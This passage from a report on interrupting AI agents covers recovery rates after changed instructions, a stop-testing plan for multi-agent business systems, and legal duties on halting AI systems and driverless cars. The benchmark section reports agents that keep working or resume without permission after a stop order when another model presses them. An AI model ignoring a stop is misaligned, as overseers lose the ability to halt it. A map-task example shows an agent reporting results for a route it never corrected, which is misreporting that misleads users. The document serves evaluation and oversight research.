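| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +0.82 | +22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | −0.04 | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +0.15 | +20% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | +0.39 | +13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | −0.50 | +3% |

The agents took about as many actions as before but wrote more text, including their reasoning. For Haiku, 93% of the extra text came from the 99 tasks that it failed both with and without the message. A longer response to an interruption therefore doesn't mean that the agent is recovering.

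Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks by then and 55% after 30 actions. A platform could measure how quickly its own agents recover, then set a similar cut-off for handing a task to a person.

Revisions depended most on the message, since hardly any agent met the corrected request without it. Retractions depended on it least, because an agent that satisfied the retracted requirement could often satisfy the others too. When Zou and colleagues split the missing information across several messages, success generally rose with each one. Opus succeeded 5% of the time with no messages and 42% with three. The agents needed this information to succeed, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions themselves help.

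One of the map tasks shows how an agent can acknowledge a change without acting on it. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the route. A test should therefore check the form, order or database rather than rely on the agent's reply.

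The study does not show how much harm the interruptions did, because it had no comparison runs in which the agents had the complete request from the start. It tested only changed instructions, not vetoes or stops, so no agent had to give up a forbidden action or resume after a long wait. No other agents were waiting for a result in these tasks.

### Stopping every agent at every step

A company can fill that gap by testing its own agents in a copy of its systems, with simulated suppliers and payments. The plan is to stop each agent just after each step of its work and record four things:

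- Dependents stalled: everyone who can't continue, including people and outside companies.
- Time until resources are free: the time from the stop until others can use everything the agent had reserved.
- Effects left behind: any orders, messages or changed records that remain half done after the platform has finished its compensations.
- Time to recover: the time from the decision to resume or abandon the work until every dependent is making progress again.

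Suppose a company has four agents. Each one reads its data, reserves what it needs, makes its change, releases the reservation and sends a report. The purchasing and shipping agents share a budget. The purchasing agent can't start without the vetting agent's report on the supplier, but nobody is waiting for the other agents' reports. The accounting agent locks the ledger, which all the others need. The table shows the predicted number of other agents that would stall in each of the 20 trials.

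| The agent stops just after it has | Purchasing | Shipping | Vetting | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read its data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reserved what it needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Made its change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Released the reservation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sent its report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half the trials should stall an agent, and the worst stalls should occur when the accounting agent stops while holding the ledger. The builder should forecast this from the wait-for graph before running the trials, because a wrong forecast reveals a mistake in the graph. For example, if the shipping agent stalls even after the purchasing agent has released the budget, the budget system may be slow to process releases, or the shipping agent may be waiting for something missing from the graph.

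The number of stalled agents is only one result of a trial. If someone pauses the purchasing agent after it has made its change, the full record might look like this.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Dependents stalled | The shipping agent |
| Time until resources are free | 15 minutes, when the platform stops renewing the lease |
| Effects left behind | An order that the supplier has confirmed but the company's records don't include |
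| Time to recover | 6 minutes |

The missing record is the most serious result, because whoever takes over the purchase might order the heaters again. A test that checked only whether the agent had stopped would not have detected the missing record.

Stopping two agents at once makes the test much larger. Four agents form six pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of steps, which adds 150 trials. Stopping three agents at once would add another 500, and stopping all four would add 625. Most of these combinations can occur, but some can't, because the purchasing and shipping agents can't both hold the budget.

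Language models also behave differently from one run to the next, so each trial needs repeating. Even if all 30 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Running every trial 30 times takes 600 runs for single stops and 4,500 for pairs.

Few companies would test every pair, so it makes sense to start with agents that share a resource or wait for each other's reports, and with a second stop that arrives while the platform is recovering from the first. The company should also test any single event that could stop everything at once, such as a lost network connection, because the worst robotaxi stalls in San Francisco and Wuhan involved many cars at the same time.

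The trials should also vary the length of the pause. Each agent should go through at least one pause shorter than its lease and one that outlasts every lease, approval and idempotency key. The company should repeat the trials for vetoes and shutdowns, since these leave different things behind, and whenever it changes the model, because the new one may respond differently to the same stop.

### A benchmark for obeying a stop

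*ForesightSafety-SAGE* already includes a group of scenarios that test whether agents obey an instruction to stop. In each, an agent is running a system such as a warehouse, a laboratory or a medicine dispenser when it is clearly told to stop. Another language model then presses it to continue, for example by pointing out that the work is nearly finished. The agent fails if it keeps working, or stops and later resumes without permission.

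Llama-4-Maverick, one of four models used to judge the results, marked an average of 12.3% of these runs as failures across 12 agents. Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, accounts for most of that average because it failed 91% of the time. Doubao Seed 1.6 failed about 25% of the time, and the other ten failed less than 10%. These figures are uncertain because the judges' ratings sometimes differed sharply. Llama-4-Maverick marked 85% of runs as failures in a related group of scenarios about accepting corrections, while the benchmark's main judge rated that group among the less risky.

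The researchers examined four of the failed runs in detail. In all four, the first unsafe action came in the third exchange or later, so a test that ended when the agent first agreed to stop would have missed it. They suggest a latch outside the agent's control that disables the tools it needs to continue and stays on until someone clears it. The stop would then no longer depend on how well the agent resists pressure.

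The benchmark does not measure the effects on everyone else, including how long they wait for anything the agent still holds and whether the work later resumes correctly. A company could use the benchmark to check whether the agent obeys, and run its own trials to check the consequences.

### Legal duties the tests should cover

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can halt them in a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and operating critical infrastructure, so an agent that only buys heaters would probably fall outside this rule. The Act does not define a safe state in detail, so a company should write its own definition, including which resources a stopped agent may still hold and who may be left waiting, and use the trials to show that every stop meets it.

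The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check which dates now apply to its system.

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, gave companies with driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED. Waymo's hotline slowed down when the San Francisco blackout had stopped its cars, so a company should test its line during a simulated failure of the whole fleet. It should also time how long the operator takes to get the car out of the way, because the 30-second limit covers only reaching the operator.

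Texas passed its law in 2025, but the main requirements became enforceable only on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies that carry passengers or goods in cars without a human driver now need the department's authorisation. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* also requires them to give the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating, how to remove the car from the road and tow it, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. A company could test the plan by giving it to a fire crew that has never seen the car and timing how long they take to move it.

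Each car must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The law sets no minimum standard of the kind Smith proposes, so a car that stops in a traffic lane might qualify. The duty also applies to failures of the driving system, so it may not cover a working car that is waiting for an answer from remote staff.

Enforcement is similarly narrow. Since 28 May the public has been able to report safety concerns to the department, which announced the complaint process in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But the department says it is unlikely to act on a complaint unless the car's operation has caused serious injury or is likely to. A car that blocks an ambulance might meet that standard, but one that holds up a street of commuters for an hour probably wouldn't. A company that tested only for compliance with the Texas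 law could miss most of the harm its stopped cars cause.
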